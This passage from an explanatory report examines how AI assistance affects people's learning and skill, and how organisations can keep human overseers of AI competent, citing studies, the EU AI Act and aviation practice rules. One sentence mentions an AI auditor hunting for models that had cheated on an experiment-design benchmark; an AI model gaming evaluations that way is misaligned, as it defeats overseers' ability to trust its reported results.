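Neither group's final rate differed detectably from its first. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with an interval ranging from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, which is outside that interval. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

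Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less vigilant without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Vigilance might return after a few weeks without the tool, while a lost ability would need retraining. But the Norwegian averages cover the whole period after the AI was removed, so they could hide a dip in the first few weeks.

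### Students and programmers who learned less

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because researchers randomly assigned who got it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics problems and then took an exam on similar ones without help. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a version that gave hints but not answers. The rest had only their books and notes. The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores, shown here out of 100:

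| | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by almost half and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. In the researchers' tests, it answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, so it might have taught pupils bad methods. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem didn't detectably worsen pupils' results on the matching exam problem. The researchers think exam scores fell mainly because pupils asked for solutions instead of working them out. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes, but it would also give pupils more correct answers to copy. The exam came at the end of the same 90-minute session, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils could do months later.

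Experienced workers can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points (about 15 percentage points) lower and wasn't detectably faster on the tasks.

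The largest gap was in questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a person most needs for checking an AI's code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks, and fixing them probably taught them this skill. However, both groups had at most 35 minutes with the library and took the quiz immediately afterwards. They were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code with less prompting from the user to harm learning more, but they didn't test one.

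Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) described a similar change in their everyday work. They said they read documentation less when using AI, and learned fewer new languages or learned them more superficially. These are their own impressions. A programmer who no longer needs a language may also lose little by not learning it well.

### When AI help teaches

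Other randomised experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better unaided essays a week later.

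Most of the students who used AI had ChatGPT explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later. This group was only 9 per cent of AI users, or about seven people, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so they might have learned less with any tool.

The instructions may explain part of the conflict with Shen and Tamkin's result. These students knew that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did, while the programmers had to finish quickly. Pupils in the Turkish study earned credit towards their grades for practice problems as well as for the exam, so they benefited immediately from getting answers from the chatbot. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied these incentives while keeping the tool and the task the same.

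A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised, in-person exams. The students knew they would have to take those exams without AI, which may matter as much as the tools' design.

*Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of AI in training separately from its use in practice. In the experiment, 336 Chinese medical students attended a 25-minute workshop on diagnosing lung cancer, where they were randomly assigned example scans with or without AI markings. They then judged 30 new scans, again with or without AI. Students rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10, and this rating was added to their score if the diagnosis was correct and subtracted if it was wrong.

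Among students who took the test without AI, those who had trained with it scored about 22 points higher than those who hadn't. Students trained without AI scored about 60 points higher when they had it during the test, so training alone provided over a third of that benefit. But students trained with AI and tested without it missed more of the cancers. Their overall scores were higher because they raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that looked only at overall scores could conclude that AI had made its trainees safer when they were missing more disease.

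Whether people learn from using AI may depend on how much they already know. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. But beginners can benefit too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

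### Using AI less

Attribution might protect skill by discouraging people from using AI. Almog's freelancers switched to the AI's answer 14 per cent less often when an evaluator could see them do it. If the housing analyst has the model summarise 30 of her 40 evaluations and reads the other ten herself, a 14 per cent cut would mean reading about four more, or 40 per cent more practice. A small cut in reliance can therefore greatly increase practice for someone who has almost stopped, though nobody knows whether 14 evaluations would be enough to maintain the analyst's skill.

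However, Almog didn't measure later ability, and the freelancers' own first answers didn't detectably improve, so people who use AI less may not practise properly.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides some evidence on the effect of supervision. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems in unsupervised online mathematics assessments fell relative to the time they spent on problems with graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. The relative fall eventually reached 11.6 per cent. Supervised assessments showed no such trend. But supervision kept students away from AI, while a rule that only required them to credit it would still let them paste in the problem.

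Using AI less can also mean learning less. If Contractor and Reyes's students had been too embarrassed to ask ChatGPT for explanations, they would probably have done worse on the test a week later. How much people use AI may be the wrong thing to change. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an AI study assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two randomised interventions. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, encouraging students to use the assistant increased their use but not their academic performance, while guiding how they used it improved learning.

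### Using it more actively

People who know they will have to describe what the AI did might question its output more and change more of it. Students in Rojas's AI section more often reported that they preferred their own answers, caught the AI's errors and modified what it wrote. But they were describing their AI use in other courses, and the guidance lecture could have had the same effect without any attribution.

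Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings show how much the manner of use might matter, and how poorly an ordinary attribution would capture it:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
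| Started with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

All of these programmers would get the tag "Assisted-by: LLM". A graded attribution saying that AI wrote the code would group those who scored 86 per cent with those who scored 39 per cent. The lowest scorers might have reported only "help with debugging", which suggests little AI use. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the scores don't prove that asking questions caused the learning. If it did, a rule meant to protect skill should require people to report what they did to understand the output, which most forms leave out.

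Prompting people to reflect can make them less likely to accept wrong AI advice. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 Chinese undergraduates answered reasoning questions, and two-thirds of the students had ChatGPT's help. Those students answered alone, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. Half of them also had to respond to a short reflection prompt before the final answer. The prompted students accepted 39.7 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4 per cent for those without the prompt, but they did not reject its advice across the board. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, seemed to reject good and bad recommendations alike.

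Ren's reflection prompt wasn't an attribution rule, and students saw it while they could still change their answers. An analyst usually fills in a disclosure form when the report is finished, though a department could copy Ren's timing by asking for the form with the first draft. Ren tested whether reflection makes people more selective, but not whether a disclosure form prompts that kind of reflection, or whether people who have reflected can do more on their own a month later.

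### Knowing what one can do alone

People who overrate their ability have little reason to practise. Ren cites earlier research suggesting that internet access inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge. In one study, *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online thought themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects than people who hadn't.

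People who use AI can make a similar mistake. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who received hints did no better than pupils with books but believed they had done significantly better. Their teachers couldn't have relied on the pupils to tell them which tool was helping.

Other AI users judged themselves more accurately. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had used the assistant reported learning less than those who hadn't, and on average they had learned less. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had raised, or would have raised, their test scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while students who had not been allowed to use it overestimated the effect. Using AI therefore doesn't always lead people to overestimate what they have learned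 from it.

Ren's reflection prompt made students better at recognising how far ChatGPT had influenced their answers. They scored 0.59 on the study's measure of this awareness, compared with 0.41 without the prompt. But people can know how much the AI contributed without knowing what they could have done alone. The housing analyst may remember that the model summarised all forty evaluations and still assume that she could have done it herself. To test that assumption, she would have to summarise an evaluation unaided.

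None of these studies followed people to see whether a more accurate view of their own ability led them to practise. Someone who discovers that she has become worse at reading evaluations might read more of them, or decide to leave the reading to the model from now on.

### What a manager learns from the record

Managers might use attributions to find out who can still work without AI, and then arrange training or assign work accordingly. None of the experiments described here tested this, and attributions are poorly suited to it. If two analysts both report that AI drafted chapter two, one may have saved an afternoon on a chapter she could easily have written herself, while the other couldn't have written it without AI.

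A run of forms can still warn a manager that an analyst may be losing a skill. If an analyst's last ten forms all show the model summarising every evaluation, the manager knows that the analyst hasn't practised summarising at work lately, though not whether she has lost the skill. But using the forms to choose whom to test would give analysts another reason to under-report their AI use. Testing everyone, including those who say they never use AI, would be fairer, and the manager wouldn't need the forms to find out who can work without AI.

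### Rules aimed at learning itself

A department that wants its staff to learn can require that directly, for example by having each analyst summarise an evaluation before seeing the model's version. She would get practice, and comparing the two summaries would show her what each had missed. The programmers who had to deal with errors themselves learned more about finding them, which gives this approach some support. But having to answer first doesn't guarantee careful use of the AI afterwards. All of Ren's students answered first, and without the reflection prompt they still accepted most of the wrong advice.

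Requiring people to explain their work makes it harder to hand in something they don't understand. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questions students about programs they have submitted. Students who expect such questions may read their code more closely, but the paper says this still needs testing and proposes comparing courses with and without the examiner. In an office, a manager could ask the analyst why evaluation 17 found higher rents. If the analyst had read only the model's summary, which wrongly said that rents fell, she would repeat the error. A manager with the evaluation open would then discover both the error and that she hadn't read the evaluation.

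Hints have been tested more thoroughly than either of these measures. Bastani's version largely prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, although pupils who used it learned no more than those with books. Teachers had to supply the correct solution and the common mistakes for each problem, which took work and makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from withholding answers and how much from better information. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared ChatGPT's hints with no help in an experiment with 274 people and found that the hints improved learning. Hints suit a trainee better than an analyst facing a deadline, because they remove much of the time saving that made the analyst use the model.

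AI can also act as a critic while the person does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures, a very large effect. According to the paper, experiments like this one randomly assign a tool rather than a way of thinking, so they can't establish that people improved because they did more of the thinking themselves. But for a department choosing a tool, it may be enough to know that people who used it got better.

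The most direct way to protect skill is regular practice without AI, which overseers also need to stay competent. This is difficult to enforce without supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Some people will also object. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) reports that a randomised experiment in a Hungarian university course had to change before the final exam after complaints reached the State Secretary for Higher Education. The researchers took the reaction as a sign that students now find AI tools indispensable.

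Attribution is easier to introduce than any of these measures because it adds a few minutes at the end of a task and doesn't change how people do the work. For the same reason, it is a weak way to teach them. It could still support a rule meant to help people learn by showing whether they follow it. If the department required each analyst to summarise five of the forty evaluations before opening the model's summaries, she could list the five on her form and attach her summaries. Her manager could then compare her summaries with the evaluations to see how well she reads, which a statement about the model's contribution would not show.

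## Keeping the people who oversee AI competent

A manager can check an analyst's summaries against the evaluations only if he can still read an evaluation himself. A manager who joined the department in 2015 learned how by doing the analysts' job by hand, but whoever replaces him in 2040 may have spent an entire career correcting a model's drafts instead.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. A computer normally ran the process, and an operator had to notice faults and take over. But operators had learned to control the process through practice. An experienced operator could bring the output to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshot, corrected too far and made the output swing up and down. An operator who had only watched the computer for years was close to being a beginner again. He would also have to take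 over when the plant was already malfunctioning, which takes more skill than usual, and he couldn't easily tell whether a strange reading came from the plant or from his own correction.

Bainbridge thought that knowledge would fade as well, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching can't replace practice with feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators wouldn't have. Some operators also seem to have disliked automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

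Overseeing a report is easier than overseeing a chemical plant in one respect, because the housing reviewer has hours to act and can reread a page. But no alarm will alert him to an error, as one eventually would if a tank overheated. A summary that reverses the finding of evaluation 17 reads as smoothly as the correct one. He'll notice the error only if he knows how to find the result in the evaluation, a skill he learned by reading evaluations.

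### Checking becomes the bottleneck

By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so people there increasingly direct and check work they used to do themselves. Science is moving the same way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The scientists also wanted more help verifying AI output, and some of the hours they saved went to checking it, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

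*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise something in its output, and they did so more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked other answers in ways the chats don't show, such as by testing them at the bench. Still, the pattern suggests that scientists focus their checking where their own knowledge is useful, which they can only do while they have that knowledge.

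Models are still poor at some of the judgments overseers have to make. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so in 77 per cent.

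Random guessing would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so there is little sign that any of them had the judgment being tested. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. However, the answer key consists of other researchers' opinions, and nobody ran the projects to see which succeeded. The experts also disagreed a great deal before the filtering. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals and 68 per cent for the confident judgments they made afterwards. So the experts clearly outperformed the models in the cases where experts agree. A laboratory that wants to automate its safety research still needs people with that judgment, and they developed it by doing research themselves.

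### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

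High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. If a European housing ministry used AI to decide which tenants get a subsidy, the Act's duties on overseers would apply. If it used AI only to summarise evaluations for a policy report, those duties probably wouldn't apply, although a mistake in the report could affect every tenant.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

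Neither article requires anyone to test overseers, sets a minimum amount of practice, or gives training an expiry date. Article 26 arguably implies a duty to maintain competence, because it applies for as long as an organisation uses the system, and an overseer who has forgotten how to judge a job application no longer has the necessary competence. But a regulator would have to show what level was necessary and that the overseer had fallen below it, which is hard if nobody ever measured the overseer's competence. The Act's preamble also explains competence chiefly as AI literacy, meaning knowledge of the tool. An employer could reasonably conclude that a half-day course on the software is enough, even if its overseers haven't judged an application unaided for years.

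The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's log must record who they were. An investigator can then find out who checked the match, but still not how good they were at checking.

An employer that wants competent overseers in 2028 will therefore have to write its own rule.

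### How pilots and doctors keep in practice

Aviation rules require pilots to practise regularly. An American airline pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must requalify before flying passengers again. Captains take a proficiency check every year, with simulator training or another check about halfway through. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand when automation may be of no use, such as when airspeed readings become unreliable.

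There is decent evidence that recent practice matters. In a 2016 simulator study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two groups fly different aircraft and choose different careers, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

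A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues is more relevant to office work. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, and this small study suggests that mental skills, the only kind used in reading evaluations, fade more easily.

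Doctors who read mammograms also have to keep in practice. American rules require at least 960 readings in two years, and the English breast-screening programme expects 5,000 a year. British readers also take regular tests on sets of difficult cases with known answers. In a 2011 study of 120 American radiologists by Diana Buist and colleagues, those who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. Again, practice may not be the only reason, because good readers may attract more work.

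In a randomised trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions on a manikin at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months, 21 per cent every six months and 15 per cent once a year. This is good evidence that short, frequent practice maintains a physical skill when a machine gives immediate feedback. The right interval for practising reading evaluations could be quite different.

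None of these studies tests the rules themselves. Every airline pilot takes the checks, so there are no unchecked pilots to compare them with. The case for copying aviation rests on the evidence about practice and the advantage of finding weak pilots in a scheduled check rather than in an emergency.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if they couldn't. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. In the housing department, an old evaluation with a known result can serve as the simulator. The reviewer should learn to ask how the researchers measured rents and whom they compared, because the next error may not be a reversed finding.

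### Dividing cases between people and AI

An overseer can also get practice from the job itself, depending on how the employer divides the work between the overseer and the AI. Usually, the person sees the AI's answer to every case and then decides. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. It measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five senior radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help the radiologists.

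The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A faint shadow could mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for most patients, it would be best for either the radiologist or the AI to decide alone.

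Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, worked out which cases should go to whom. Their participants were members of the public who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with an estimate from GPT-4o of the probability that it was true, and the researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 70 per cent of the statements given 70 per cent were true. Call this probability *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see it. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when *x* is above one half and false otherwise, so it is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy for each statement is then:

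*W*(*x*) = the largest of *V*(*x*), *x* and 1 − *x*

When GPT-4o's probability estimate was 50 per cent, its verdict was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62 per cent of the time. When its estimate was close to 0 or 100 per cent, people who saw it did worse than they would have by simply following it. People and the AI were equally accurate at estimates of about 33 and 69 per cent, so a person should decide when the estimate falls between those values, and the AI should decide otherwise.

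A second experiment, with new participants, tested the resulting policy against alternatives:

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3 per cent, so people added something. But nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made no detectable difference.

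The division also affects how hard people try. In the first experiment, participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the probability at one half. Some of this reduction is sensible, and it lowered the quality of people's own information only slightly. But someone who spends the day confirming confident answers gets less practice from each case than someone who gets only the uncertain cases and so has a reason to think about each one.

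Those cases will become rarer as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, cuts the share of statements that should go to people from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. Sending those statements to people, rather than leaving everything to the AI, then raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point, down from 2.3 points. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, predicted accuracy would be 83.0 per cent, against 86.4 per cent for Sol alone. These predictions assume that people respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. They are also based on data from lay people, who have less to contribute than specialists would.

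The most accurate division of work may therefore be a poor way to maintain skill. A team that used to judge all 1,000 statements would judge 139. It would never see the AI's confident errors, which are the ones an overseer most needs to recognise. Neither experiment measured whether people's skill changed over months of working this way.

A department could avoid this by also sending people a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, without showing them its answer. Sampling five per cent of the other 861 statements would give people 43 more to judge, or almost a third more practice. The department could keep the AI's verdict unless the person disagreed and a second look showed that the AI was wrong, so the extra checks would take time but not reduce accuracy. It could also use the sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong when it is confident.

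People would need to learn how accurate their judgments were. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were badly overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem, perhaps because professionals know their own abilities better. A department can't tell which problem its reviewers have until it compares their unaided judgments with the right answers.

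### Using attribution records to schedule practice

Pilots and airlines can apply the 90-day rule because they keep records of take-offs and landings. An attribution rule could provide similar records for people who oversee AI, but most such rules require a record of what the AI did, not the record of unaided work that a practice rule would depend on. Most also cover the author of the work but not the reviewer, who oversees the AI.

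Suppose the housing department's form has a line for evaluations that a person summarised before opening the model's summary, and reviewers fill it in as well. After three months the forms show:

| | Evaluations handled | Read before the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst | 40 | 10 |
| New graduate | 40 | 0 |
| Reviewer | 12 | 0 |

The graduate may never have learned to read an evaluation, and the reviewer has stopped practising that skill. The manager might have worried only about the graduate without the reviewer's row.

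The same forms show which work had no independent human check. Here, nobody has compared chapter two with the twelve evaluations it cites. The manager can give six of them to the graduate and six to the reviewer, and ask them to write down the main finding of each before looking at the report. At 15 minutes an evaluation, this would take the reviewer an hour and a half. The graduate would need longer, and someone to go through his answers with him. One of them will probably discover that evaluation 17 found higher rents, and both will get some practice at checking.

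They have to do it in that order because a reader who has already seen the claim that rents fell may look for the figure that fits it. He would still have read the evaluation, but the manager could learn little from his agreement with the model, as with the radiologist and the faint shadow.

The form alone may not do much. Bainbridge points out that plants made operators keep a log so they would stay attentive, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". An analyst can just as absently, or falsely, tick a line saying she read without AI help. A model could also write any summary attached to the form, so she should occasionally write one in a room without AI.

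The department should also set the same minimum for everybody, as aviation does, so that nobody can avoid the reading by under-reporting AI use. The manager can then use the forms to choose what each person reads, but not to decide who has to practise. This still depends on fairly honest forms, and authors in other fields disclose only a small part of their AI use. No published study appears to have tested using attribution records to schedule practice, so a department that tries it should start small and measure what its people can do without AI.

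### Whether overseers will still need the skill

Institutions regularly let skills lapse, and they are often right to. Airlines no longer carry navigators who can fix a position by the stars. If models become better than people at reading evaluations, having a person spend an hour and a half reading them may waste public money.

Models already beat experts at some work that overseers would have to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models design experiments in AI research. A separate AI model wrote the code and ran each experiment, so that only the design counted. The study recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, but the leading models' efficiency on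 this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An ordinary expert who reviews such a model's experiments may reject more good ideas than bad ones.

Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983. A plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. She called this "an impossible task" and thought the operator could only judge at a higher level whether the decisions were acceptable.

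The main reply is that models do best where somebody can quickly measure whether they are right. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with fast feedback. The proposals in Baig's test had no such feedback, and the experts did better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that scientists published in the same fields in 2026. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who can judge only presentation would miss most of that difference. The gap extends to ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

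These results describe late 2026, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap they found. But people also use their skill to check the measurements that are supposed to show when that skill is no longer needed. In the fact-checking study, the researchers examined by hand 20 cases where GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the answer key, and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for models that had cheated, then confirmed every case it flagged themselves. Someone who can't do the task would have to accept the answer key and the auditor's findings without checking them.

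A better model also doesn't reduce the harm as much if its overseers get worse. Suppose the housing department's model makes ten serious errors a year and reviewers who are in practice catch 60 per cent of them. Four reach the minister. A new model makes only five, but the reviewers stop practising and catch 30 per cent:

Old model, practised reviewers: 10 × 0.4 = 4

New model, unpractised reviewers: 5 × 0.7 = 3.5

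New model, practised reviewers: 5 × 0.4 = 2

The department has halved its model's errors but gained almost nothing. Bainbridge similarly wrote that the most successful automated plants may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. The argument weakens as errors become rarer. If the model makes one serious error in ten years, even reviewers who catch nothing can miss only one, and the department might do better to spend the money on a second, independent model.

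Whether analysts need to keep practising depends on the skill. They can safely forget how to format a reference list, because software can check the result and a mistake does little harm. They still need to be able to read an evaluation as long as nobody has an easier way to discover that a summary is wrong. The department can stop having them practise this later if the model's record justifies it, but starting again would be much harder once the last person who could teach the skill had retired.

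## Testing a rule before relying on it

An attribution rule can appear to work without achieving its purpose. If every analyst in a housing department files a disclosure form and every reviewer reads it, the department will record full compliance even if its reports contain as many errors as before. The department can find out whether the rule reduces errors by trying it on some teams first.

### Choosing what to measure

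The department should first write down what the rule is for, because each purpose calls for a different measurement:

| Purpose of the rule | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Telling readers how staff produced a report | How accurately readers can say what the AI did |
| Making authors check the AI's output | Errors still in the draft when it reaches the reviewer |
| Directing reviewers to errors | Share of known errors they correct, and how many correct passages they flag |
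| Protecting skill | Scores on unaided tests months later |

Speed and satisfaction are easier to measure than accuracy, but they can mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A department that measured only its reviewers' speed and opinions would have judged the display a success.

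The department should also decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the time people spend on the form. Otherwise, its managers may be tempted to call any improvement large enough.

### Assigning teams by lot

The department could draw lots to decide which teams use a one-line tag, which use the full form and which make no statement. It should assign whole teams, including the reviewers who handle their reports, because the rule may change how analysts write as well as how reviewers read. If the teams chose for themselves, the most conscientious might pick the full form and make it look better than it is.

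If the department wants every team to adopt the rule eventually, it can draw lots to decide the order in which teams start. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose this design for studying how automated checking tools affect people's skill. Each month, the department would compare teams already under the rule with teams still waiting. A better AI model or a busy season would affect both groups, so the department wouldn't mistake its effects for the rule's.

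### Separating honesty from behaviour

Suppose analysts report using AI for 60 of 100 reports before the rule changes and 40 of 100 afterwards. They may be using AI less or hiding it more. If the department's logs show AI use in 70 reports both times, disclosure has fallen from 86 to 57 per cent of logged use. The department has to keep the same logs for every team, whatever form of attribution the team uses.

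Logs don't capture AI use on private phones, so the department could also ask analysts to write a short brief on a computer that records what they do, then fill in the usual form a week later. The trial's organisers could then count the uses each analyst left out and those reported by mistake. People who know they are being recorded will probably try to report honestly, so this exercise would reveal forgetting and confusion better than deliberate concealment. Managers shouldn't see any individual's results.

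### Seeded errors at the airport

To calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch, the department has to know how many errors there were, and experts often disagree about that. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged whether each of 50 clinical decisions by an AI contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the person who plants them knows the right answer.

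Airports have used this method for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns whether it was a projection. The system also alerts her if she misses one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). After finding a projection, she has to examine the bag again without it. Her score is the hit rate, the percentage of projected threats she detects.

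*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projections per screener gave scores reliable enough to compare groups. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, required 214 on average. Screeners with higher scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

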